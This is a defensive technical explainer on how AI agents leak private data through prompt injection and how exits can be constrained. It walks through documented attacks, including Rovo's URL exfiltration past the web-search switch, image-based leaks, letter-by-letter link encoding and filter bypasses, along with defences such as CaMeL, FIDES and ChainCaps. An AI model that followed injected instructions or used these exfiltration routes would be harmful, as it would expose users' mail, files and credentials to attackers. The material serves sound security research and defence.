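Both bypasses changed the form of the address and kept the argument that persuaded the agent. They show that Perplexity's filter was incomplete, but not that a rule in code is the wrong kind of defence. A list of permitted addresses would probably be safer than a list of forbidden ones. If the agent had been allowed to open only addresses that begin like ordinary web addresses, the browser would have blocked both disguised versions.

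Even with that rule, attackers could reach the computer in other ways. Many developers control programs on their own machines through local web pages, whose addresses can look like those of ordinary websites. In another Zenity test, Comet opened such pages and used the AI tools behind them to give the attacker full control of the computer. Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Edge tried to block these pages, but the researchers quickly got around both.

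The block on files also doesn't protect accounts that are open in the browser. In a second attack on Comet that also started from a calendar invitation, the agent used the victim's unlocked 1Password extension to take over their entire password vault. 1Password said the cause was how Comet's agent worked, not its own product. According to Zenity's announcement, Perplexity had dealt with the underlying problem in the browser before the March disclosure.

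Ordinary browsers protect logged-in accounts with the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. But an agent can read a page on one site and then act on another. The University of Washington paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, based on tests in January and February 2026, concludes that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's defences against injection.

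Asking the user for permission is not a dependable substitute. Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome, which began with a request to summarise the inbox, worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting. Forbidding one action can also fail if another service will perform it. OpenAI had stopped Atlas from clicking the final button in a purchase, but in one test it filled an Amazon basket, changed the delivery address to the attacker's and asked Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order.

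## How data leaves, and limits on what an agent may send

Exfiltration means moving private data to a place the attacker can read. In an agent, data moves from a private source, such as a mailbox, into the model's context, then leaves through an exit, which is any action that sends text to someone else. Ordinary software performs that action, so the software can block it even if an attacker has fooled the model. Willison thinks exits are generally the easiest of his three conditions for data theft to remove.

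OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a reason to control what an agent sends as well as what it reads. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack using an email that looked like a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. The email claimed that the user's assistant had full authority to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new employee process. OpenAI argues that detecting such an email is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A rule limiting what data an agent may send can work without detecting the deception.

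### Five exits

| Exit | What makes the request | What the user sees | Where software can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments passed to an attacker's tool | The host's MCP client | A normal answer, and sometimes a dialog showing part of the arguments | In the host, before it sends the call |
| A web address the agent opens | A browsing tool, on the provider's servers or the user's machine | Often nothing | In the tool, or in the network it uses |
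| An image or link in the agent's answer | The user's browser or app, immediately for an image and after a click for a link | A picture, a blank space or a link | In the interface, before it displays the answer |
| A message sent with a legitimate tool | The mail or chat service | Sometimes a confirmation dialog, and later a copy among the sent messages | In the host before the call, or in the mail service before delivery |
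| A shared object, such as a calendar event | The calendar or file service, which stores the data until the attacker looks | A new event or file, if the user notices it | In the host before the call, or in the sharing settings |

A defence works only if it controls the software that makes the request. A firewall around the provider's servers can block requests from a browsing tool that runs there, but it can't stop an image from loading in the user's browser. A filter in the chat window can stop the image from loading, but it can't block the browsing tool's requests.

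Data often leaves through images because they load without a click. Many assistants write their answers in Markdown, which can embed an image by its web address. To show the image, the interface requests that address, which sends any data in it to the attacker's server. The server can return a real picture so that nothing looks wrong.

In some messaging apps, links can also leak data without a click. When someone uses an agent through Slack or Telegram, the app may fetch a preview of any link in the agent's message as soon as it arrives. PromptArmor reports that the agent OpenClaw is exposed this way by default on Telegram.

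Data can leave through a shared object without any request to an outside server, as Miggo showed with a new calendar event. This route also looks the most like the agent's ordinary work.

Two actions that each look safe can let data out when combined. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that could email the user's own inbox without approval. These emails could contain outside images, which sent data to the attacker when the user opened the message. Microsoft's file storage service can create download links that work without a further login, so an attacker who obtained a leaked link could download the file.

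### The exit that stayed open in Atlassian Rovo

An administrator who tries to close an exit may close only part of it. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes such a case in Rovo, the AI assistant for Atlassian's workplace products. These include Jira, which tracks work as tickets, and Confluence, which holds shared documents. The attack went as follows:

1. An administrator has switched off Rovo's web search for the whole organisation.
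2. A user uploads a guide to organising tickets, which contains hidden instructions, and asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets.
3. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as the task requires.
4. Following the hidden instructions, Rovo adds the text of tickets and documents to the address of the attacker's website, and opens that address with its tool for retrieving web pages.
5. The attacker reads the text in the website's log.

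Rovo did not ask for approval before opening the address. A user who returned to the chat would find sensible suggestions for the tickets and no trace of the theft.

Turning off "Enable web search" removed Rovo's tool for searching the web but left its tool for opening the results. An administrator could reasonably believe that Rovo no longer had access to the web. But the theft depended on Rovo's ability to make requests to outside servers, which it still had.

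According to PromptArmor, the underlying flaw was that the retrieval tool would open any address the agent had constructed. Even if that tool were fixed, data could still leave through Markdown images, which Rovo also displays. PromptArmor pointed out this second route but did not demonstrate a full attack through it.

PromptArmor says the instructions could arrive in a support ticket from outside the company instead of in the uploaded file, so the user would not need to upload anything.

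PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May 2026, and Atlassian assigned it a case number two days later. Atlassian did not answer two more messages, and PromptArmor published on 5 August, with Rovo still vulnerable. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a second company, Varonis, had independently got Rovo to leak data by a different route, which is now closed. PromptArmor is the only source for the finding that the attack got past the web-search switch, and The Hacker News could not confirm a later fix.

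### Removing images and links

The simplest output constraint changes the agent's answer before the interface displays it. Gemini, for example, does not load any images from outside addresses. Google says this makes Gemini immune to the method used in EchoLeak, an earlier attack that stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by getting it to display an image.

Google checks each link in Gemini against Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites, and replaces suspicious ones with the words "suspicious link removed". An attacker can register a new domain for each campaign, so a service that relies on a site's reputation may have no record of it. The harmful part of the address is also the private data at the end, which is unrelated to the site's reputation.

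These filters make an assistant only slightly less useful. An answer cannot include a chart from an outside website, and an email summary may occasionally lack a link the user needs. But the filters cover only one of the five ways data can leave. Tenable found that Gemini filtered images, redirected links through a google.com address and cut off suspicious answers. Tenable's researchers therefore looked for a way to send data out through a tool, and reported a vulnerability in Gemini's browsing feature.

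Companies have not agreed on whether a leak through an image is a security flaw. Checkmarx reports that Microsoft did not commit to fixing such a leak in Copilot Chat because the company did not consider it a vulnerability. Google has been inconsistent across its products. In November 2025, five months after Google described Gemini's image filter, a researcher reported the same kind of leak in Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. The researcher, whom Willison quotes, says Google classed the report as "intended behavior".

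### Lists of permitted destinations

A list of permitted destinations can restrict both image loading and the agent's own browsing. For images, a website can send the browser a content security policy, a set of rules that includes the domains from which a page may load material. For an agent's tools, the host or a network filter checks each request against the list.

Willison collected four cases, reported between September 2025 and January 2026, in which data escaped through a permitted domain:

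| Product | Permitted domain | How the data reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Agentforce, Salesforce's agent for sales and customer service | A Salesforce domain whose registration had expired | The researchers registered the domain themselves |
| Google Antigravity | `webhook.site` | Anyone can create an address there and read the requests it receives |
| Superhuman, an email assistant | `docs.google.com` | The data went into a Google Form that belonged to the attacker |
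| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work | Anthropic's own interface for developers | The agent uploaded files with the attacker's access key, and the attacker could then retrieve them |

Superhuman and Salesforce fixed their flaws. Salesforce also stopped its agent from producing links to domains it does not trust.

Only the Salesforce case involved a lapse in maintaining the list. The other three domains were working as their owners intended, and one of them belonged to Anthropic, which made the agent. A domain name identifies who runs a service, but anyone with an account there may be able to read what arrives. A permitted domain is safe only if no untrusted person can receive data through it, which is very hard to confirm for a site as large as Google Docs.

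In Antigravity, the list also controlled only one part of the product. PromptArmor found three further leaks that did not require Antigravity's browser tools, though it notes that a user might expect the list to protect them. Similarly, when the file-viewing tool blocked access to a file of passwords, the agent read it by running a command.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two more reasons not to rely on lists of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites can redirect visitors to another address, so checking the first address may miss the final destination. A short list also produces many warnings about harmless sites, which can train people to dismiss warnings.

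OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the domain:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web automatically, records the addresses of public pages. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to load a page or image, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent can load it without asking.
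4. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

The reasoning is that an address already public independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private data. In Rovo's case, the attacker's home page might have passed this check, but the address with the Jira tickets at the end would not have been in the records. The check also doesn't have to detect the private data, so encoding the data would not help the attacker.

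The restriction also interferes with legitimate addresses that are new, personal or missing from the records. In an example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, a user who lives in London asks where to buy a car, and ChatGPT uses that location to offer a link to a search for cars in London. The link is useful, but it also reveals to the website where the user lives. Some website owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, so ChatGPT requires approval for every link to them.

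Anthropic uses a different rule for Claude's web fetch tool. According to Willison, the tool can open an address only if the user supplied it or Claude's search tool returned it, so Claude cannot put private data into a new address and open it. Developers who use the tool in their own products can add a list of permitted domains. But the developer version also accepts addresses from users' messages and some tool results, and applications often put strangers' text in both.

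### Cutting off the network

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, limits requests to outside services, which blocks more of the ways data can leave. According to OpenAI's announcement, browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. If the agent requests an address that contains private data, the attacker's server never receives the request.

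OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what users give up. Search results may be out of date or missing, and ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers. Deep research, agent mode and downloading files for analysis do not work. Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for documents and programs, cannot connect to the network. Users can still upload files and generate images. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* calls the trade-off significant, and OpenAI recommends the mode only to people and organisations with sensitive data.

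Lockdown Mode does not cover everything. It has no effect on network access in the coding agent Codex, and a user can switch it off for a single chat. In workspaces that a company manages, it also does not automatically disable connected apps. Administrators have to decide which ones to allow, and OpenAI ranks the risks for them:

- OpenAI advises against both reading from and writing to an app the company does not trust.
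- Writing to a trusted app is also high risk if an attacker might be able to see the result.
- Writing to a trusted app is a medium risk if only trusted people can see the result.
- Reading from a trusted app is a medium risk too, mainly because it gives the agent private data that could leave by another route.

Even reading from an untrusted app is high risk, because a read request includes arguments, which go to the app's publisher. The poisoned calculator leaked data this way. The rule on writing to trusted apps covers shared objects, including Miggo's calendar event, so a company that follows OpenAI's advice would not let an agent create events in a calendar that outsiders can see.

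A network restriction must also work as described. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), written for the network security company Cato Networks, reported three ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. In each, the attacker sent an email, which Copilot retrieved when the user made an ordinary request. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through the address of an image, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft's documentation described a sandbox that blocked outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks using them.

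Blocking data leaks one route at a time is slow. EchoLeak had already drawn attention to Copilot's images about a year before ReLeak, yet an image URL was again one of ReLeak's three routes for getting data out.

### Fixed formats and narrow channels

An agent has to send data to the outside tools it calls. A free-text argument can carry a whole conversation, or an SSH key, as the calculator's `sidenote` did. A fixed format limits each argument to a choice from a list, a date, or a number within a range. The host checks each call and rejects any argument that does not fit.

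The host or an administrator must set the format of a tool's arguments, because a malicious publisher would define them as free text. Restricting the format works for a currency converter, which needs two currency codes and an amount, but not for a translator or an email tool, which must handle text that nobody can list in advance. Gavish does not say whether Google's policy engine restricts the format of arguments. OpenAI's published designs focus on web addresses and network access.

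A fixed format makes a leak slower without stopping it. If a field accepts *k* different values, the agent's choice of value can convey up to log₂ *k* bits of information. A field with 16 values carries 4 bits, since 2⁴ = 16. To send a secret that has *N* possible values, the agent needs *n* calls, where *n* is the smallest whole number for which

*k*^*n* ≥ *N*.

An eight-digit code has 100 million possible values, or about 26.6 bits. Six calls with a 16-value field can encode only about 16.8 million values, but seven can encode about 268 million, so seven calls are enough to send the code.

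| What the field accepts | Possible values | Bits per call | Calls needed for an eight-digit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 27 |
| One item from a list of 16 | 16 | 4 | 7 |
| Any date in one year | 365 | 8.5 | 4 |
| Any valid date from year 0000 to 9999 | about 3.65 million | 21.8 | 2 |

The last row shows that a strict-looking format may restrict little. Two calls to a calendar tool that accepts any date could carry the whole code. Limiting the dates to a single year doubles the number of calls.

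A host can also limit how many calls the agent makes, though the limit has to be well below the number the attacker needs. Six calls with the 16-value field would narrow 100 million possible codes to about six, few enough for the attacker to try them all. A single call would leave 6.25 million.

These figures assume the agent encodes the secret perfectly, so they are the best case for the attacker. Each extra call is another chance for the agent to make a mistake or for someone to notice. But the formula counts only the arguments. If the attacker can also see which of two tools the agent calls, that choice conveys another bit.

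Whether a narrow channel is acceptable depends on the secret. Sending a 30,000-character contract through the 16-value field would take 60,000 calls, at 8 bits per character and 4 bits per call. But a single call could reveal whether one company plans to buy another, because the answer is just yes or no.

Lists of permitted web addresses have the same weakness, because the choice among them can also convey information. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had exploited this weakness in Claude. At the time, Claude's fetching tool could also open links in pages it had already fetched. Paul built a website that had a separate link for each letter and gave Claude a pretext for spelling out the user's name by following the links. Claude's choice of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer, even though Claude never constructed an address itself. A choice among 26 letters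 conveys about 4.7 bits, slightly more than the 16-value field.

Anthropic said it had already found the flaw itself, and fixed it by no longer letting the tool follow links in pages it had fetched. Claude can now open a linked page only if the user provides its address or a search returns it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that OpenAI's approach, which checks links against public addresses, also leaves a narrow way for data to leak, as OpenAI acknowledges.

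### Checking the content and asking the user

Some defences scan outgoing text for sensitive data, such as anything that resembles a credit card number or password, or passages copied from private files. This can cover all five ways data can leave, and it lets most ordinary messages through.

A check on outgoing data works best when the attacker sends the data openly and in one piece. A check for eight-digit codes will not flag a single choice from a list of 16 items, even if seven such choices together encode all eight digits. Many secrets also have no recognisable form. "Lunch with Priya" could be an innocent appointment or evidence that somebody is looking for a new job. The check can also block data the user wants to send, such as a telephone number for a restaurant booking.

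It is more useful to check whether the text contains something the agent learned from a private source. OpenAI says that Safe Url, its name for ChatGPT's protection on web addresses, is designed to detect when information from a conversation would go to a third party. It compares the address with public ones, so it doesn't have to search for the information itself. Emails can't be checked this way, because a newly written email has no public copy to compare it with.

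When Safe Url detects a possible leak, ChatGPT either blocks the request or shows the user the information it would send and asks for confirmation. The same mechanism covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in deep research. Apps inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that asks for the user's consent if it detects unexpected communication. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, so the confirmation is for the remaining cases.

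Of these constraints, only confirmation can take the user's wishes into account. It could have stopped the Rovo attack, in which the user had no reason to send tickets to an unknown website. But the user needs to understand what they are approving. In the car search, "London" is visible at the end of the link. If an attacker has the agent encode the same information as random-looking characters, the user can judge only the destination. OpenAI's warning therefore says that the link may include information from the conversation and advises the user to make sure they trust the link.

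Confirmation also fails when the software does not classify an action as sending data out. Copilot Cowork emailed the user and Gemini created Miggo's event, both without confirmation. People tire of confirmation prompts, so a product cannot require them for every action.

### Harm that sends nothing out

An agent that cannot send data out can still follow an attacker's instructions to delete appointments, open a house's windows or recommend a product. These actions don't need to send private data to the attacker, so an output constraint designed to prevent data theft won't necessarily stop them. OpenAI acknowledges that even in Lockdown Mode, instructions hidden in an uploaded file can lead ChatGPT to give a wrong answer.

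Running a program is riskier, because the program can open its own network connection. In LayerX's test, Claude downloaded and ran a script with all of the user's permissions. Such a script could have sent files out directly, bypassing any filter on Claude's links, images or tool arguments. Only a restriction on the computer's network access could have blocked that, and the script could still have deleted the files.

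Fixed formats and content checks do little against fraud either. A refund of £400 to a valid account number fits the required format and contains no secret. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will try to deceive or threaten the worker, and the employer expects some to succeed, so its software limits how much the worker can refund.

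## Permission scoping and the separation of data from decisions

Permission scoping restricts which tools and data an agent can use and which actions it can take, either for a given task or in general. The usual standard is least privilege, a long-standing principle of computer security that a program should have only the permissions its task requires.

An agent's login often allows far more than its task requires. The credentials an assistant uses to look up today's meetings may also let it delete every event in the calendar. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised, so other software has to impose the narrower limits. Rostamzadeh and colleagues consider the host especially well placed to do this, because it has both the tool's schema and the model's intended call before anything irreversible happens.

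Narrow permissions can stop many attacks even if the model follows every injected instruction. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tested this with seL4, an operating system kernel that lets each program use only the resources it has explicit permission for. A script stood in for an agent under the attacker's full control in 747 attack cases from AgentDojo, a widely used prompt injection test with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. The attacks succeeded in 48 percent of cases when the script could use every tool and in 7 percent when its tools were restricted. The attacks that still succeeded presumably needed only tools that the user's task also needed.

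A model can also choose the restrictions. Tool Filter, a defence tested with AgentDojo, asks the model which tools a task needs before it reads any outside data, and removes the others. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, and 20 on one with Tool Filter.

### Three tasks for a calendar assistant

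Suppose a calendar assistant has three tasks, and the host grants permissions separately for each one.

| Task | Smallest permissions | What a malicious invitation could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read today's events | Read events dated today | Mislead the user, for instance by claiming that another meeting is off |
| Move a meeting | Read the busy times in one week; change the start and end of the event the user named | Influence the choice of the new time, if the agent reads the attacker's notes |
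| Email the attendees | Read one event's title, time, place and guest list; send one message to those guests | Put false text or a link into an email that the guests trust; obtain the email, if the attacker is a guest |

None of these permissions would let the assistant open a window, run a program or create an event, so limiting it to them would have stopped both LayerX's attack and Miggo's. Restricting the data to busy times, without titles or notes, also keeps out the attacker's text unless the attacker wrote the event that the user wants to move.

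Emailing the attendees is the riskiest task. The sender of an invitation is normally an attendee, so an attacker who sent the invitation also gets the email. If the assistant has the rest of the week's appointments in its context, the email can include those appointments. The host therefore has to limit what the assistant has read as well as whom it can email.

The host must also identify which event the user means before the assistant reads any notes, because an instruction planted in them could redirect the change to a different meeting. Where a calendar service offers only one permission for all changes, the host can enforce narrower limits by checking each call's arguments.

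### Safe permissions that combine into an unsafe path

People tend to ask for all three tasks in one conversation. The assistant can then read a private appointment under the first permission and email its details under the third, even though each permission is as narrow as before.

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what it calls "permission laundering". An agent reads a spreadsheet of salaries, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for every call, but the salaries should never have left the company.

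Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for such combinations. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve the agent's actions. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers sabotage, because property C includes changes such as deleting an event.

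Meta uses an email assistant as an example. Developers can let it read mail only from trusted senders, which removes property A (untrustworthy input), or withhold private data, which removes B. They can also restrict C (changing state or communicating externally) by letting it write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft before it is sent. A calendar assistant can hardly work without private data, so it has to ignore strangers' events or ask before it moves or sends anything. Connecting an unvetted MCP server also gives an agent property A, even if the agent never opens a message from a stranger, because the server's tool descriptions are untrustworthy input.

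An agent can also change its combination during a session. In Meta's example, it first does research on the web, then permanently gives up outside communication before it accesses internal systems. The rule is easy to apply but coarse, because it treats access to one lunch appointment much like access to a whole mailbox. Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

### Authority that shrinks as tools are chained

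ChainCaps makes finer distinctions by giving every piece of data a budget, which is the set of places it may still go. A proxy between the agent and its MCP servers keeps track of the budgets. When a tool *t* turns inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the proxy calculates

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ).

Here *B* is a budget, Pass(*t*) is the largest set of permissions that the tool's output can ever have, and ∩ keeps only the permissions that all the sets share. Suppose the agent may show the salaries to the user but not send them, and may do both with the industry figures. It may then only show the user a summary of the two, so the proxy blocks the email. Data never regains a permission that one of its sources lacked, however many tools the agent uses.

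The proxy can't trace an argument to the specific words in the model's context that led to it, so it treats everything in the context as a source. This is safe but restrictive, since reading one salary file can block unrelated emails for the rest of the conversation. ChainCaps blocked 45 percent of a set of difficult legitimate tasks, or 20 percent when it reset the context's budget at the start of each task.

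Jiang and colleagues ran the main test on five models, with 56 attacks and 26 legitimate tasks, three times each:

| | Without ChainCaps | With ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, by model | 25.2–67.8% | 0–4.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed, by model | 100% | 96–100% |

The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds per call. Most of the attacks that still worked did so where the proxy could not follow the data, for example when the agent wrote a script and ran it later.

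Someone has to write a manifest for each tool, a file listing what the tool can do and where its data may go. With expert-written manifests, ChainCaps blocked every attack in a separate test and completed every legitimate task. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3 percent of the attacks and completed half of the tasks. A checklist raised the share of attacks blocked to 90.9 percent, so much of the expertise seems fairly easy to pass on.

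Sandboxing covers some of what the proxy misses, and it could have contained the script in LayerX's attack. But a sandbox controls which channels an agent can use, not what goes through them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox lets an agent send email, an attacker can still have the agent put sensitive data into a plausible message.

### What people approve

The Rule of Two relies on human approval whenever a task needs all three properties. Approval works only if people notice bad requests, and recent experiments suggest they often do not.

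*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested requests that can look harmless by themselves. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv` and then ask to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all unobjectionable.

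The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
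| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. The benefit of rearranging it is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points with a 95 percent interval that includes zero. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They would probably do worse in ordinary use, where such requests are rare and people have less reason to look for them.

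In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, though no attacker was involved. People who had to approve every action let through 40.3 percent of the excessive ones. They approved selectively, since 88 percent let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 21 percent let it post publicly that the user was travelling. They seem to have judged actions by whether they looked useful, and a well-written injection also looks useful.

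Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions the agent asked about. Overall, the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed each action individually. They also had fewer questions to answer, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is imperfect, partly because Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment.

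Neither experiment lasted long enough to show how months of prompts affect people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives some evidence from real use. It analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without explaining its effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, so products should not treat it as growing trust.

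Software can check the same evidence without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files the agent derived from which sources. In one test, it detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations. In another, where it could block actions on its own, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent.

### Planning before reading

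A more ambitious approach prevents untrusted text from choosing actions. In 2023, Willison proposed dividing an agent into one model that has tools but never reads untrusted text and another that reads it but has no tools. Google DeepMind developed this idea into a complete system, CaMeL, in 2025.

Suppose a user writes, "Email everyone coming to Tuesday's budget review and tell them which room it's in." CaMeL works as follows, according to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*:

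1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program. It has not read the calendar.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results in variables that the planning model never reads.
3. Where the program needs to find something in a text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an address or a room.
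4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their labels against a policy, and allows or refuses the call.

For the budget review, the program might look like this:

```python
event = find_event(date="2026-12-08", title="budget review")
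room  = extract("Which room is the meeting in?", event.notes)
send_email(to=event.guests, text=room)
```

An instruction in the notes to search the mailbox for passwords can't add a line to this program, because the program is already written when the second model reads the notes. That model also can't search a mailbox. Even if the attack completely controls the model's output, the worst result is a bad value for `room`.

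### Acting on what a message contains

Some requests depend on text that the planner has not read. If a user asks an agent to check three emails and schedule any meeting they request, the agent has to find out whether there is such a request. FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues introduced, keeps the usual step-by-step agent loop and hides only the untrusted text:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES replaces their text with the names of variables.
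2. The planner has an isolated model check for a meeting request. That model can answer only yes or no.
3. The planner reads the answer. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the date, time and participants into a fixed structure.
4. The planner passes this structure to the calendar tool without reading it.

The answer carries one bit, so an attacker can influence whether the agent creates an event but can't use the answer to propose another action. The isolated model could also choose from a short list, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding the email or sending an out-of-office reply. In LayerX's test, where the user told Claude to "take care of it", such a list would have limited the event to triggering a few ordinary office tasks, none of which involved running a program.

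FIDES uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dev another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. A policy can then allow the agent to send a message only if untrusted text did not influence the decision to send it or the choice of recipients, and every recipient has permission to read the contents.

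### What a malicious event can still change

These designs stop a calendar event from adding steps, but the event's author still supplies some of the values. In the budget review example, three things can go wrong.

The second model may return the wrong room. If it can return any text, an attacker can make it return "Room 4, register first at this link", and the guests will get that message from a colleague's address. If it can return only the name of a room in the company's building, the attacker can only send people to the wrong room. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) warn in *APPA* that a fixed format guarantees a value's form but not its truth, so a manipulated model can still choose a false value that the format allows.

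The event's organiser wrote the guest list, so it may contain an address that does not belong there. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would block the attack but also the user's legitimate request, while accepting the guest list would let the attacker's address through. Asking the user to confirm the recipients is a reasonable compromise, because the question is short and concrete.

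The event can also influence which part of an existing program runs. If the user asks the assistant to email the guests only if the meeting has moved, whoever writes the event's notes can decide whether the email goes out. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this "branch steering". The attacker can choose among the actions the planner provided for, but can't introduce new ones.

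Text meant for the user is even harder to protect. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker posted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews of the hotel the user wanted. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the attacker's recommendation. Similarly, a calendar assistant that separates data from decisions could still tell the user that a job interview is cancelled if an attacker put that claim in an invitation.

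### The cost in completed tasks and computation

CaMeL's first results appeared to show only a small loss of performance. In 2025, it solved 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, against 84 percent for an undefended agent, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026). The guarantee prevents untrusted data from directing the program, but the data can still contain false values.

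The costs of FIDES were higher. With its policy checks on, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo, and so did an ordinary agent with the same checks. The difference was in how many tasks they completed when nobody was attacking. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Simulated accounts | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
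| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

An ordinary agent loses most of its permissions as soon as it reads one untrusted message, because the whole context then counts as untrusted. FIDES recovers some of them by hiding the message in a variable. It did badly on travel tasks because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables, but its score there rose to 68 percent with OpenAI's o1, a better reasoner. Other losses will remain however good the model is, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which FIDES is designed to prevent.

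CaMeL lowers task completion even with stronger models, though by less. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 industrial tasks in which a main agent delegates work to four others. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Label checks can reduce task completion more than planning does. *SPA* (2026), another system that plans first, completed 53.0 percent of AgentDojo's tasks without label checks and 29.0 percent with them. The checks lowered attack success only from 0.4 percent to zero. AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to add actions, which planning first already prevents, so a test with more false recipients and amounts would probably show a larger benefit from the checks.

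Some of the best results from 2026 come from systems that help the agent continue after a block. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to reorder a shirt. It needs a code from the user's email, where an advertisement tells it to buy diet pills. The software refuses to buy any product not in the user's order history and tells the agent why, and the agent then tries again with the shirt. Across four benchmarks, this method reduced attack success from 30–74 percent to 0.2–14 percent and improved task completion by up to 12.7 percent. On one of them, AgentDyn, the agent completed more tasks than an undefended one and no attack succeeded. However, the researchers prepared policies for the individual tasks, partly by hand, whereas a real assistant needs a suitable policy for requests that nobody has anticipated.

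APPA also gives the agent ways to continue, such as getting approval for one exact call or reading untrusted text in a temporary copy of the conversation. It completed 64.2 to 91 percent of its tasks, and Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. This result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.2 percent for attacks of the same kinds.

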